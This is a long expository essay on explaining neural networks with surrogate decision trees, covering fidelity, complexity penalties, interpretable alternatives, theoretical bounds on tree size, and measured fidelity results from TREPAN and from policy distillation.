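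People also tend to like simple explanations. Tania Lombrozo tested this in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007) by asking participants to diagnose aliens with two symptoms, which could be explained by one disease or by two. Participants favoured the single disease and needed disproportionately strong evidence to switch to two. Some who chose an unlikely single disease later overestimated how common it was.

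This result is mixed for small surrogates, because people may be more willing to read and accept them but may also accept them when the surrogates are wrong. A lender might believe a three-test tree over a more faithful eight-test tree because the smaller one is neater.

Philosophers of science also defend surrogates on the grounds that a false model can still help people understand something. The ideal gas model falsely assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract each other, yet it explains why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher argues that surrogates such as LIME's can work in the same way, by leaving out details of the network so that the important patterns are visible. Andrés Páez similarly argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that explanations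 should aim at understanding, and that this allows a looser requirement of truth, as long as the explanation suits its users and their purposes.

The comparison with gases works only if the surrogate's users know where it fails. Physicists know that the ideal gas model breaks down at high pressures and near the point where a gas turns into a liquid. A fidelity of 90% doesn't show where a surrogate fails, so someone has to look for the inputs on which it disagrees with the network. Physicists also drop forces that barely affect the result, whereas a complexity penalty drops rules that affect few inputs, even though those rules may decide whether the people they cover get a loan.

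### How a small surrogate can mislead

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not rely on surrogates. If a surrogate agrees with the network 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. A perfectly faithful surrogate wouldn't have this problem, but it would make the network unnecessary.

Anyone who can run the network can partly answer this objection by giving it the same applicant and discarding the surrogate's explanation if the two outputs differ. They can also test a hypothetical change, such as lower debts, on both models. But a customer who receives only a printed path can't do either check.

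A surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different variables, so matching outputs are not enough to show how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin says COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate could use race to predict the scores well even if COMPAS never received that information.

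A complexity penalty can make this mistake more likely, because using one variable as a proxy for two others makes the surrogate smaller. Suppose a tree that tests age and criminal history differs from the network's output on 7% of inputs, and a tree that tests only race differs on 8%. With a penalty of 0.02 per test, the disagreement rate plus the penalty is 0.11 for the first tree and 0.10 for the second. The method therefore selects the tree based on race, although the network uses only age and criminal history.

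A researcher can catch this error by changing only a person's recorded race and running the network again. If the output never changes, race has no direct effect. As with TREPAN's extra examples, though, the altered record may be unlike any in the data, and the network's behavior on such records may not matter.

Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. This name would make clear that ProPublica's model described a pattern in the scores rather than how COMPAS calculated them. The surrogate would be just as useful for predicting those scores.

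A surrogate also can't remove the practical problems of a complicated model. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If people enter 1% of them incorrectly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms contain at least one mistake. A three-variable surrogate doesn't change that, since COMPAS still needs the whole form, but replacing COMPAS with a three-variable model would reduce the share to about 3%.

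### Is the complicated model necessary?

Rudin recommends replacing the complicated model with an interpretable one. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, particularly for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. She cites a list of three rules about age, sex and previous crimes that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from understanding the models, which helped the team find mistakes in the data.

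*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a study by the statistician David Hand from more than 15 years earlier, in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

Billa and colleagues ran a much larger test of interpretable models in 2026, comparing 16 methods on 216 datasets. The choice of model mattered more when the task was to predict a number. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up a separate curve for each variable and sometimes extra terms for pairs of variables, did best on this task. Decision trees did clearly worse, and linear models did worse still. When the task was to choose between two classes, EBMs had only a slight advantage, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The test included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by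 using an interpretable model instead.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) provides figures for the comparison with black-box models. The table gives average accuracy on four collections of classification datasets. CatBoost combines many decision trees. TabICLv2 is a foundation model, a large network trained in advance, and it reads the new dataset's labeled examples as part of its input.

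| Collection | Datasets | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against CatBoost. EBMs are within one percentage point of CatBoost on three collections and two points behind on TALENT. TabICLv2 leads EBMs by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Logistic regression, the simplest model in the table, trails all the others by a wide margin. The gaps are larger for numerical predictions, where the normalized error is 0.48 for TabICLv2, 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.60 for EBMs. All of these models learned from at most 1,600 rows, so the gaps could differ on larger datasets.

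Eisenberg and colleagues narrow the gap with their own model, which calculates each prediction with a linear rule and comes within 1.6 points of TabICLv2 on all four collections. But the rule changes from one input to the next, and TabICLv2 helps determine its weights. A reader can see how the variables add up to a score but not why they have those weights.

None of the interpretable models in this comparison is a single decision tree. *XNNTab* (2025) tests trees on seven datasets and scores them by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives every class equal weight. The trees scored below an ordinary neural network on all seven, by margins ranging from less than one point to 18 points. They averaged seven points below XGBoost, another combination of many trees.

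Part of that gap may come from how algorithms build trees. Rudin asks whether it is fair to compare CART, which dates from 1984, with a deep network from 2018. Billa and colleagues tested a newer algorithm called GOSDT, which searches for the best small tree instead of choosing one test at a time. Its trees were much smaller than standard ones and performed almost as well, but took about 100 times as long to train. So a standard tree may be larger than the problem requires.

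The evidence on additive models, the family that includes EBMs, is stronger. Billa and colleagues say that *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence against the supposed conflict between accuracy and interpretability, but they find it odd that its criteria rank decision trees low on interpretability. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the conflict as still contentious, partly because researchers have no objective measure of interpretability to compare with accuracy.

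These results are a good reason to try an EBM or a small tree before a network when choosing a new model, but they don't help explain a decision that a network has already made. If a bank used a network to refuse a loan, a different model with the same accuracy might have approved it, and explaining that model would not explain the refusal.

### Explanations that are too short

Small explanations can also leave out things people want to know. Igor Kononenko reported in *Inductive and Bayesian Learning in Medical Diagnosis* (1993) that doctors found decision trees too short. A tree might diagnose a patient from a handful of symptoms, which the doctors considered a poor description of the patient. They preferred naive Bayes, which lists the evidence for and against a diagnosis from all the symptoms.

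Todd Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of a music recommender's explanations in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013). Soundness is how truthfully an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system it describes. Completeness was more important for helping participants understand accurately how the recommender worked. Participants also thought more complete explanations were more worth the effort of reading. When soundness was very low, they found the explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them.

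A complexity penalty that removes a test from a tree can make the explanation less complete, because it leaves out a variable, and less sound, because the tree then gives the same prediction for cases that the network treats differently. The study had only 17 participants and did not use tree surrogates, so it can't establish how many tests a tree should keep. But it is evidence against assuming that readers always benefit when an explanation leaves things out.

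Johannes Fürnkranz, Tomáš Kliegr and Heiko Paulheim tested whether people prefer short rules in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models* (2020). They collected about 3,000 judgments from online workers on which rules seemed more plausible. The workers showed no strong preference for shorter rules, and in some domains they slightly preferred longer ones.

The two studies counted different things, so this result need not contradict Lombrozo's. A second disease is an extra assumption about the alien that might be false, while a second condition in a rule is usually a fact the reader can check. "Refused because of a low income and high debts" gives more evidence than "refused because of a low income," so it may sound more convincing even though it is longer.

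A convincing explanation can still be hard to understand. Fürnkranz and colleagues connect their results to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed statement more likely than a less detailed one that it implies. A longer rule might seem plausible just because it mentions familiar variables. The doctors may have preferred more symptoms for a similar reason, or they may have been right that the trees ignored useful information. Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing what people can do with explanations of different sizes, not just asking for their opinions.

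### More than one kind of simplicity

Räz questions whether simplicity can explain why people understand trees. Linear models and small trees are both easy to understand, but for different reasons. In a linear model, an extra $1,000 of income changes the output by the same amount for every applicant, so a person who knows how the model behaves in one place knows how it behaves everywhere. A tree has no such regularity, so a person can't infer its behavior for applicants with high incomes from its behavior for those with low incomes. People understand a tree by seeing how it divides applicants into groups and looking up the prediction for each group.

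Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to understand: more input variables, larger size, more complicated curves for single variables, and more complicated interactions between variables. A model that is simple in one of these ways can be complicated in another. Even a fairly small tree can contain interactions among many variables, but people can still follow it because each interaction is a series of yes-or-no answers.

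Räz still agrees that only small trees are interpretable, and that they become less so as they grow. The objection is to treating size as one quantity with the same meaning for every model. LIME's formula can accommodate this objection, since Ribeiro and colleagues describe Ω as a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability" and let it take a different form for each family of models.

The reader of a soft tree has to interpret a weighted sum at each node, as in a linear model, and keep track of how the nodes divide up the inputs, as in a standard tree. Soft trees also lack an advantage of small standard trees, whose readers can ignore most of the variables.

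Anyone designing a complexity penalty for soft trees therefore has to decide how many extra variables in a test are as bad as one extra test. Räz finds the same problem in multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method that combines features of linear models and trees. MARS penalizes both the number of variables and the number of splits, and Räz says there is no theoretical justification for any particular balance between them. Penalizing depth alone avoids this decision, because a test with 784 variables then counts the same as a test with one.

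### Predicting, auditing and justifying

How much fidelity a person can give up depends on what the surrogate is for. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) similarly argues that, in medical AI, a lack of understanding of a model is a problem when it gets in the way of a particular purpose.

Suppose a loan adviser wants to predict whether a bank's neural network will approve a client. A small surrogate that is right 95% of the time may be good enough, and it doesn't much matter if it uses different variables from the network. If applicants with long job tenures usually have high incomes, the surrogate can test job tenure instead of income. The prediction fails if that relationship changes, for instance when the bank starts lending to retired people. The surrogate can also leave out rare cases, as long as the client isn't one of them.

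An auditor can't ignore rare cases, because the network may treat a small group unfairly. Overall fidelity hides errors on small groups, so the auditor needs a larger surrogate or separate fidelity figures for each group. But an auditor can tolerate false alarms, since running the network again will show whether a suspicious rule is real. An incomplete explanation can still reveal a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post showed that the classifier relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting." That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

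Grote describes a similar fault in models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many of them relied on text in the image or the position of the patient's shoulders instead of signs of disease. A surrogate can expose this fault without reproducing every diagnosis, as long as it includes the variable that causes it. If a complexity penalty removes that variable, the surrogate will make the model look safer than it is.

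Justifying a decision to the person it affects requires the surrogate to match the network most closely, but only in that person's case; the rest of the tree can be inaccurate. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused them because of high debt, then debt must actually have affected the network's output. A surrogate with 99% overall fidelity is no use to the applicant if it is wrong about them, or if it used debt as a stand-in for something else. Grote would have doctors explain to patients how the model works rather than rely on a generated explanation, because interpreting charts and statistics is too much of a burden for patients. The doctor then needs enough detail to recognize when the model is wrong and overrule it, which may be more than a patient would want to read.

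## Mathematical results on how large a tree must be

How much fidelity a small tree loses depends on the rule the network has learned. For a few simple rules, one can calculate this loss exactly.

### A rule that compares two variables

Suppose a network approves a loan whenever the applicant's income, x1, is higher than their debts, x2, with both amounts on the same scale from 0 to 1. On a square with x1 running across and x2 running up, the boundary between approval and refusal is the diagonal x1 = x2. A standard tree can only cut the square vertically and horizontally, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

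One way to build the staircase is to divide the square into k vertical strips of equal width and cut each strip once, at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. This tree has 2k leaves. In each strip, it is wrong on two triangles, each with an area of 1/(8k²). Over all the strips, these triangles cover 1/(4k) of the square. If applicants are spread evenly over the square, the tree and the network disagree on the same share of applicants.

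| Strips | Leaves | Depth | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 5% |
| 25 | 50 | 6 | 1% |
| 250 | 500 | 9 | 0.1% |

No standard tree with the same number of leaves does better. Every leaf covers a rectangle. If the diagonal crosses a rectangle over a width of t, the rectangle contains a square of side t that the diagonal cuts in half. Whatever the leaf predicts, it is wrong on at least half of that square, an area of t²/2. The widths add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. A tree with L leaves therefore disagrees with the network on at least 1/(2L) of the inputs, and the strips achieve this minimum. Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes ten times as many leaves, but only three or four more levels of depth.

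A single weighted split, x1 − x2 > 0, reproduces the rule exactly. It has two weights and a threshold, whereas the 50-leaf tree has 49 thresholds and is wrong 1% of the time. A soft split also reproduces the rule if the lender only wants a yes or no, because σ(β(x1 − x2)) is above 0.5 exactly when x1 is larger than x2.

A standard tree could also use just one test if its input variables included the difference between income and debts. The size of a standard tree therefore depends on the choice of variables as well as on the network.

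Allowing weighted splits never increases the number of tests required, because a test on one variable is a weighted split whose other weights are zero.

### Parity

The parity of n yes-or-no answers is whether the number of yeses is odd or even. A standard tree that computes parity has to test all n answers on every path, because changing a single untested answer would change the result. It therefore needs depth n and 2ⁿ leaves, or 1,024 leaves for ten answers and over a million for twenty.

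Allowing slightly lower accuracy does not make the tree much smaller. After nine of the ten answers, the number of yeses is still as likely to be odd as even, so a tree of depth 9 agrees with the network on only 50% of inputs, the same as guessing. A tree with 90% fidelity must send 80% of the inputs to leaves at full depth, which takes more than 800 leaves.

Among functions of k yes-or-no variables, parity requires the largest standard tree. Boix-Adserà (2024) notes in *Towards a theory of model distillation* that a tree of depth k with 2ᵏ leaves can represent any such function.

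Parity needs a much smaller tree when splits are weighted. The tree can count a yes as 1, add up the ten answers and compare the total with different thresholds. There are only 11 possible totals, so the tree needs 11 leaves and a depth of 4. Its ten tests all use the same sum, so a reader only has to understand one sum. A network with one hidden layer of ten units can also compute the parity of ten answers, so even a small network may require a very large standard tree.

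### Rewriting a network exactly as a tree

Weighted splits can also be useful beyond these special cases. Many networks are made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units are positive, the rest of the network computes only weighted sums of the original inputs.

*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to turn networks that control machines into trees. Each node tests whether one unit is positive. Earlier tests have determined whether the units that feed into it are positive, so this test is a weighted split on the inputs. At the bottom of the tree, a few more splits find the largest output, which determines the network's action. The tree gives the same action as the network for every possible input.

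Chang and colleagues call the result a soft decision tree, but every input follows one path, so it is a hard tree that splits on weighted sums of the inputs. A standard tree can't do the same in general, since at any finite size it makes some errors even on the rule x1 > x2.

The exact tree can be very large. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) gives an upper bound of 2ᵀ linear regions for a ReLU network with T units, and describes these regions as "shards as opposed to boxes." Chang and colleagues shrink the tree by omitting any test whose answer follows from earlier ones. They prove that the number of nodes then grows at most polynomially with the width of the hidden layers, for fixed numbers of inputs, outputs and layers.

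However, the power in this bound depends on the number of inputs, because each hidden layer multiplies the bound by its width raised to that number. For a network with two hidden layers, doubling both widths multiplies the bound by 16 with two inputs and by 256 with four. For a network that reads 784-pixel digits and has one hidden layer, doubling the width multiplies the bound by 2⁷⁸⁴.

Chang and colleagues tested networks with two inputs, which drove a simulated car up a hill, and networks with four, which balanced a pole on a cart. Converting each network to a tree took less than a minute. With the tree, software could check whether the controller would reach its goal, and this check was up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for the pole. Chang and colleagues propose using the tree for these checks and still running the machine with the network.

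These gains are for software, and nobody tested whether people could read the trees. A tree with perfect fidelity can also be more complex than it needs to be. In the paper's small worked example, the tree tests whether an input is above 0 and then whether it is above 0.001. It outputs the third action if both are true and the first action otherwise, so the second test alone would be enough.

### Matching decisions and matching probabilities

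Chang and colleagues match the network's decisions, but a surrogate may also have to match its probabilities. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, shows how different these two goals can be. Kumar studies how hard it is for a network to imitate a tree, rather than the reverse.

The networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs, which can be as wide as necessary. The measure of complexity is Radon total variation, roughly the smallest total size of the weights that can produce a given function. Kumar considers a tree that outputs 1 inside a box, such as a certain range of incomes and debts, and 0 outside it.

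| What the network has to match | Cost |
|---|---|
| The sharp jump from 0 to 1 | Infinite |
| Every test softened with a straight ramp, two or more variables | Generally infinite |
| Every test softened with σ, two or more variables | Infinite |
| One test softened with σ | Finite |
| The whole box blurred evenly in all directions | Finite, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of variables |
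| Only the decision, after applying a threshold | Finite |

The third row describes a soft tree with one variable per test. Its cost is infinite only if inputs can be any size. Over a limited range, such as incomes up to $1 million, a network can match the same smooth function at a finite cost. For the blurred box, the bound is proportional to (3.84/σ)ᵈ, apart from a small factor and the volume of the box, where σ is the width of the blur and d is the number of variables. With a blur of 0.1, each extra variable multiplies the bound by about 38.

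Matching only the decision has a lower cost because the network's output can change gradually outside the box. Kumar constructs an output that equals 1 inside the box and falls below 1 outside it, so a threshold of 1 recovers the box exactly. Making the output fall more steeply brings it closer to the tree's output but raises the bound on the cost. With five variables, doubling the steepness multiplies the largest term in the bound by 32.

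Kumar also trained networks to recognize a five-dimensional box. As the hidden layer grew from 8 to 256 units, the fit improved and the cost estimated from the squared weights rose from 24 to 375. Moving the threshold could substantially improve the decisions without changing the network.

These results imply that a small standard tree may reproduce all of a network's decisions but misrepresent its probabilities, jumping from 0 to 1 where the network's output changes gradually. Fidelity measured on labels would not reveal this.

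### Recovering a tree from inside a network

Even if a small tree matches a network, an algorithm still has to find it. Boix-Adserà studies when an algorithm can do this in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

The inputs are yes-or-no variables, and the network must already compute the same function as some small tree. Each partial path from the tree's root, such as "the applicant has a job and no previous default," must also correspond to a weighted sum of the outputs of the network's internal units. That sum must equal 1 when every condition on the path holds and 0 otherwise, without using very large weights. Boix-Adserà bases this last assumption on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode important features as weighted sums of their units.

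The algorithm starts with single conditions and tests whether a weighted sum of the units can reproduce each one. It discards those that fail, adds another condition to each of the rest and tests again. It then assembles the best tree from the combinations that passed. The running time is polynomial if all inputs are equally likely, but for other distributions it can also grow exponentially with the tree's depth.

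The method is fast because it uses the network's internal workings. The problem is NP-hard for an algorithm that can only feed inputs to the network and observe its outputs, as TREPAN does. No such algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Boix-Adserà tested the method on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 variables, using five trees at each depth from 2 to 5. At depth 5, the most thorough search tested about 539,000 combinations of conditions, or 0.02% of the possible ones, and recovered trees that agreed with the originals on 97% to 100% of inputs. The narrowest search recovered trees that agreed on only 69% to 81%.

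The theorem guarantees that the recovered tree is no larger than the one the network implicitly computes. If that tree is small, the result may be readable. But these networks had learned from small trees, and Boix-Adserà says that networks also learn functions that no small tree represents. A running time polynomial in the size of the tree helps little with the parity of twenty answers, because that tree has about a million leaves.

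### Tests that make no difference

Tree size is not always a good guide to how much a person has to know about one decision. Consider a lender who refuses anyone with a previous default or a current bankruptcy:

- Has the applicant defaulted before? If so, refuse. If not, go on.
- Is the applicant bankrupt? If so, refuse. If not, approve.

A bankrupt applicant with no previous default goes through both tests, but the bankruptcy alone is enough for a refusal, whatever the answer to the first test.

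The three-test loan tree from earlier has the same problem. The refused applicant's path includes an income above $30,000, but a lower income would also have led to a refusal, so the debts and the short job tenure are enough to explain the decision. For an applicant who passes the income test and has held a job for more than five years, the debt test doesn't matter. Two of the tree's four paths contain a redundant test, and removing these tests cuts the average explanation from 1.9 tests to 1.6.

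Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that this redundancy can be arbitrarily large. Their example extends the lender's rule to m conditions, any of which is enough for a refusal. Whatever the order of its tests, even the smallest possible tree has a path on which the first m − 1 conditions are false and the last is true. That path has m tests, but the last test alone determines the answer.

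They also found redundancy in trees from textbooks, surveys and learning algorithms. In published trees from methods that search for the best small tree, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One path tested five variables when two were enough.

A computer can easily remove the redundant tests. The algorithm ignores one variable on the path at a time and checks whether the input could then reach a leaf with a different prediction. If so, the variable stays in the explanation; otherwise, the algorithm drops it. An earlier paper, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), gives a way to check for redundancy in time proportional to the size of the tree.

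Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. Their algorithm weakens that conclusion, since it quickly finds an explanation from which nothing more can be removed. But a person following the tree by hand still has to answer the redundant questions, because they can't tell in advance which answers will matter. The shorter explanation is more useful to an applicant who wants a reason for a decision than to an adviser who wants to predict one.

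If the tree is a surrogate, the feature checked by a redundant test may still affect the network's output. For example, low income might increase the network's confidence in a refusal, even if it doesn't change the tree's decision.

### Depth and the number of variables

Depth can also overstate how complex an explanation is when a path tests the same variable repeatedly. In the 500-leaf staircase, a path can have nine tests, but its rule might simplify to "x1 is between 0.504 and 0.508, and x2 is below 0.506," which has only three numbers and two variables. The rule is easy to check, but someone who sees only this path can't tell that the network is comparing the two variables.

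Souza and colleagues call the number of distinct variables on a path its explanation size. They prove that a tree can keep its maximum explanation size as small as possible without being very deep. For any set of n training examples that a tree can classify perfectly, some such tree has the smallest possible maximum explanation size and a depth of at most 2D + log₂ n, where D is the smallest depth of any such tree. With 1,000 examples and D = 6, the depth is at most 21.

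The proof starts with a tree whose tests have one branch for each value of a variable, so no path has to test a variable twice. It then replaces each test with a series of yes-or-no questions about that variable, much like a search through an alphabetical list. The extra questions make the tree deeper but add no variables. Souza and colleagues limit the extra depth by arranging the questions so that common values take fewer steps.

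A tree can't always have both the smallest depth and the smallest explanation size. Souza and colleagues construct datasets for which making the tree shallower by a constant factor increases the explanation size by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. A penalty on depth alone can therefore favor a tree that uses more variables. In tests on 20 real datasets, their algorithm produced much smaller explanations than CART at similar accuracy.

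### How hard explanations are to compute

A short explanation is useful only if someone can find it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is for a computer to answer four questions about a prediction. All variables are yes-or-no, and the networks use ReLUs. The tree results cover a slightly broader class of diagrams, in which branches can rejoin.

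| Question | Tree | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would alter the prediction? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the prediction? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do these particular facts guarantee the prediction? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs with these facts get a "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

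Every entry in the table except "polynomial" means that no efficient method is likely to solve every case. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, because even checking a proposed answer can be hard. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions instead of finding one.

All four questions are easier to answer for trees than for networks, but finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is hard even for a tree. The algorithm of Izza and colleagues instead finds a sufficient set from which no fact can be removed, though a different set might be smaller.

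Neither standard trees nor linear models are easier on every question. Trees with weighted splits, which Barceló and colleagues did not study, include both as special cases. Finding the smallest sufficient set is therefore at least as hard for them as for a standard tree. Counting is at least as hard as for a linear model, and one weighted test is enough to make it hard.

*Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds a similar advantage for trees and linear models over networks with explanations such as "the bank would have refused you even if your income had been $10,000 higher." *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that the advantage can disappear if explanations may only use realistic inputs and a neural network determines which inputs are realistic. The difficulty then comes mainly from that network, even when the model being explained is a tree.

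Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability. For example, a linear model with 784 variables is easy for a computer to analyze but hard for a person to read. Computationally hard problems can also be solvable in practice. Vidal and Ferry report that leading solvers for one common class of optimization problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

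### Worst cases and trained networks

None of these results determines how large a tree a particular trained network needs. That size depends on the function the network learned and the inputs it receives.

The number of leaves a standard tree needs to approximate the rule x1 > x2 depends on how the inputs are distributed. If they are spread evenly over the square, the tree needs 50 leaves to reduce its disagreement with the network to 1%. If one variable is always above 0.5 and the other is always below it, the single test x1 > 0.5 matches the network perfectly with two leaves. If all the inputs lie in a band where x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.1, the tree needs 264 leaves to reach 1% disagreement, because many more of the inputs are close to the diagonal x1 = x2.

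The same caution applies to upper bounds. A network with T units can have at most 2ᵀ regions, but it may use fewer, and neighboring regions often lead to the same decision. A tree that imitates a trained network might need far fewer leaves than the bound allows, or the network might have learned something like parity. To find out, a researcher has to fit trees of different sizes and measure their fidelity on the inputs that matter.

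## Measured fidelity of standard trees as they grow

When researchers grow a surrogate tree one test at a time, the first few tests often provide most of its fidelity to the network. After that, fidelity improves slowly on some tasks, stops improving on others, and occasionally falls.

### TREPAN's trees

TREPAN, the 1990s algorithm that has the network label extra examples, builds tests of the form "at least m of these n conditions hold." It starts with the best single condition and tries adding others, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. If the first condition is "debts above $10,000," the next candidates might include "debts above $10,000 or a short job tenure" (at least one of two) and "debts above $10,000 and a short job tenure" (two of two).

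A test that combines several conditions can replace many ordinary tests. On the task of recognizing protein-coding regions in DNA, Craven and Shavlik used TREPAN to extract trees with 10 tests on average, while C4.5 needed 155 when it learned directly from the data. Counted by conditions, the sizes were 36 and 155. TREPAN's trees agreed with the network on 92.4% of test cases and were slightly more accurate than C4.5's, at 91.4% against 90.3%.

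In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) let the trees grow to 31 tests. As each tree grew, TREPAN kept the version that best matched the network on held-out examples.

| Task | Fidelity | Tests in the tree | Conditions in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 96.0% | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Stress in English words | 91.0% | 26.2 | 68.8 |
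| Promoters (DNA sites where gene copying starts) | 89.1% | 11.7 | 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 89.3% | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Congressional votes | 96.8% | 11.5 | 29.7 |

On five of the six tasks, the chosen trees had 9 to 12 tests on average, which suggests that further tests rarely improved fidelity. TREPAN also merges branches that end in the same prediction, so the final trees are somewhat smaller than the ones it grew. On the sixth task, word stress, fidelity kept rising with tree size, and Craven thinks the trees needed more than 31 tests.

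The promoter trees had about nine conditions per test, and a single such test matched the network better than much larger trees with one variable per test.

### Extra examples for the lower tests

TREPAN generates extra examples because few of the original ones reach the tests lower in the tree. When Craven turned this off, fidelity on the heart-disease and promoter tasks often fell as the tree grew. Turning it off made little difference on the protein-coding task, which started with 20,000 examples.

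On the telephone task, the trees matched the network considerably better without the extra examples. The variables in that data depend on each other in ways that TREPAN's generator did not account for, so many of the examples it generated were misleading.

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) generate examples more efficiently than an older method called born-again trees. They describe the inputs as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and sample directly from the part that satisfies all the conditions on the path to a node. The older method samples from the whole distribution and discards every input that takes a different path, so if one input in 1,000 reaches a node, it has to generate about a million inputs to get 1,000 useful ones.

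Bastani and colleagues used their method and CART to imitate neural networks on five datasets, and their trees had higher fidelity on all five. For the classification tasks, they measured fidelity by the F1 score, treating the network's labels as correct. CART scored 0.949 on breast cancer, 0.820 on prostate cancer and 0.964 on skin diseases, while their trees scored 0.956, 0.842 and 0.997.

They also varied the size of the tree, using a random forest (a combination of many trees) that predicts diabetes risk and a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Their trees beat both CART and born-again trees at every size. The extra examples especially helped larger trees by keeping them from fitting chance patterns in a small sample.

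Repeated extractions from the same model can produce different trees. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of the corresponding nodes had the same variable and threshold when their algorithm used 2,000 samples per node, and 67% when it used 20,000. For born-again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%. Two auditors who extract trees from the same model may therefore get different explanations, even if both trees have high fidelity.

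### Near-ties and costly mistakes

Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that forecasts the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree had to predict whether the network would forecast a rise or a fall. With only its first test, the tree reached a fidelity of nearly 80%, and growing it to 31 tests barely improved on that.

This is less of a failure than it looks, because many of the network's forecasts were so close to zero that a tiny difference could turn an expected rise into an expected fall. The tree matched the large forecasts better. In a trading simulation, its profits and losses closely followed the network's, even though the final tree had only five tests.

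The result was similar for a network that controls elevators. A tree with four tests matched the network's action in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. Most disagreements occurred where the network's scores for stopping and continuing were nearly equal. Fidelity measured on labels counts each of these disagreements as a full error.

A fidelity score can make a serious mistake look minor. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of turning game-playing networks into trees. In the video game Pong, two methods produced trees with equivalent fidelity, but one scored −7.6 and the other 21.0, the highest possible score.

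A wrong action by the tree changes which situations come next. Suppose a game has 200 steps, and the tree errs in 0.1% of the situations that the network normally meets. That averages 0.2 mistakes per game. But a mistake can lead to a situation that the network never encountered, where the tree has learned nothing useful and keeps making mistakes. If one mistake can ruin up to 200 steps, the average loss can be as high as 40 steps per game.

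Li and colleagues also tested trees of six sizes on three simpler control tasks. The table shows the average score, or reward, of trees trained only to copy the network's actions. Higher is better, so −95 is better than −117. The node limits match the number of tests in full trees of depth 1 to 6.

| Maximum nodes | Balancing a pole | Driving up a hill | Swinging up a jointed arm |
|---|---|---|---|
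| 1 | 70.4 | −117.4 | −84.3 |
| 3 | 175.7 | −118.3 | −85.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | −107.7 | −82.4 |
| 15 | 176.9 | −111.1 | −86.7 |
| 31 | 190.0 | −105.5 | −93.6 |
| 63 | 190.8 | −95.0 | −85.1 |
| Network | 200.0 | −63.2 | −102.0 |

On the pole task, most of the improvement comes as the tree grows from one node to three. On the hill task, trees improve more slowly with size, and even the largest performs far worse than the network. On the arm task, size makes no clear difference, and every tree outscores the network, so none of them matches its behavior exactly.

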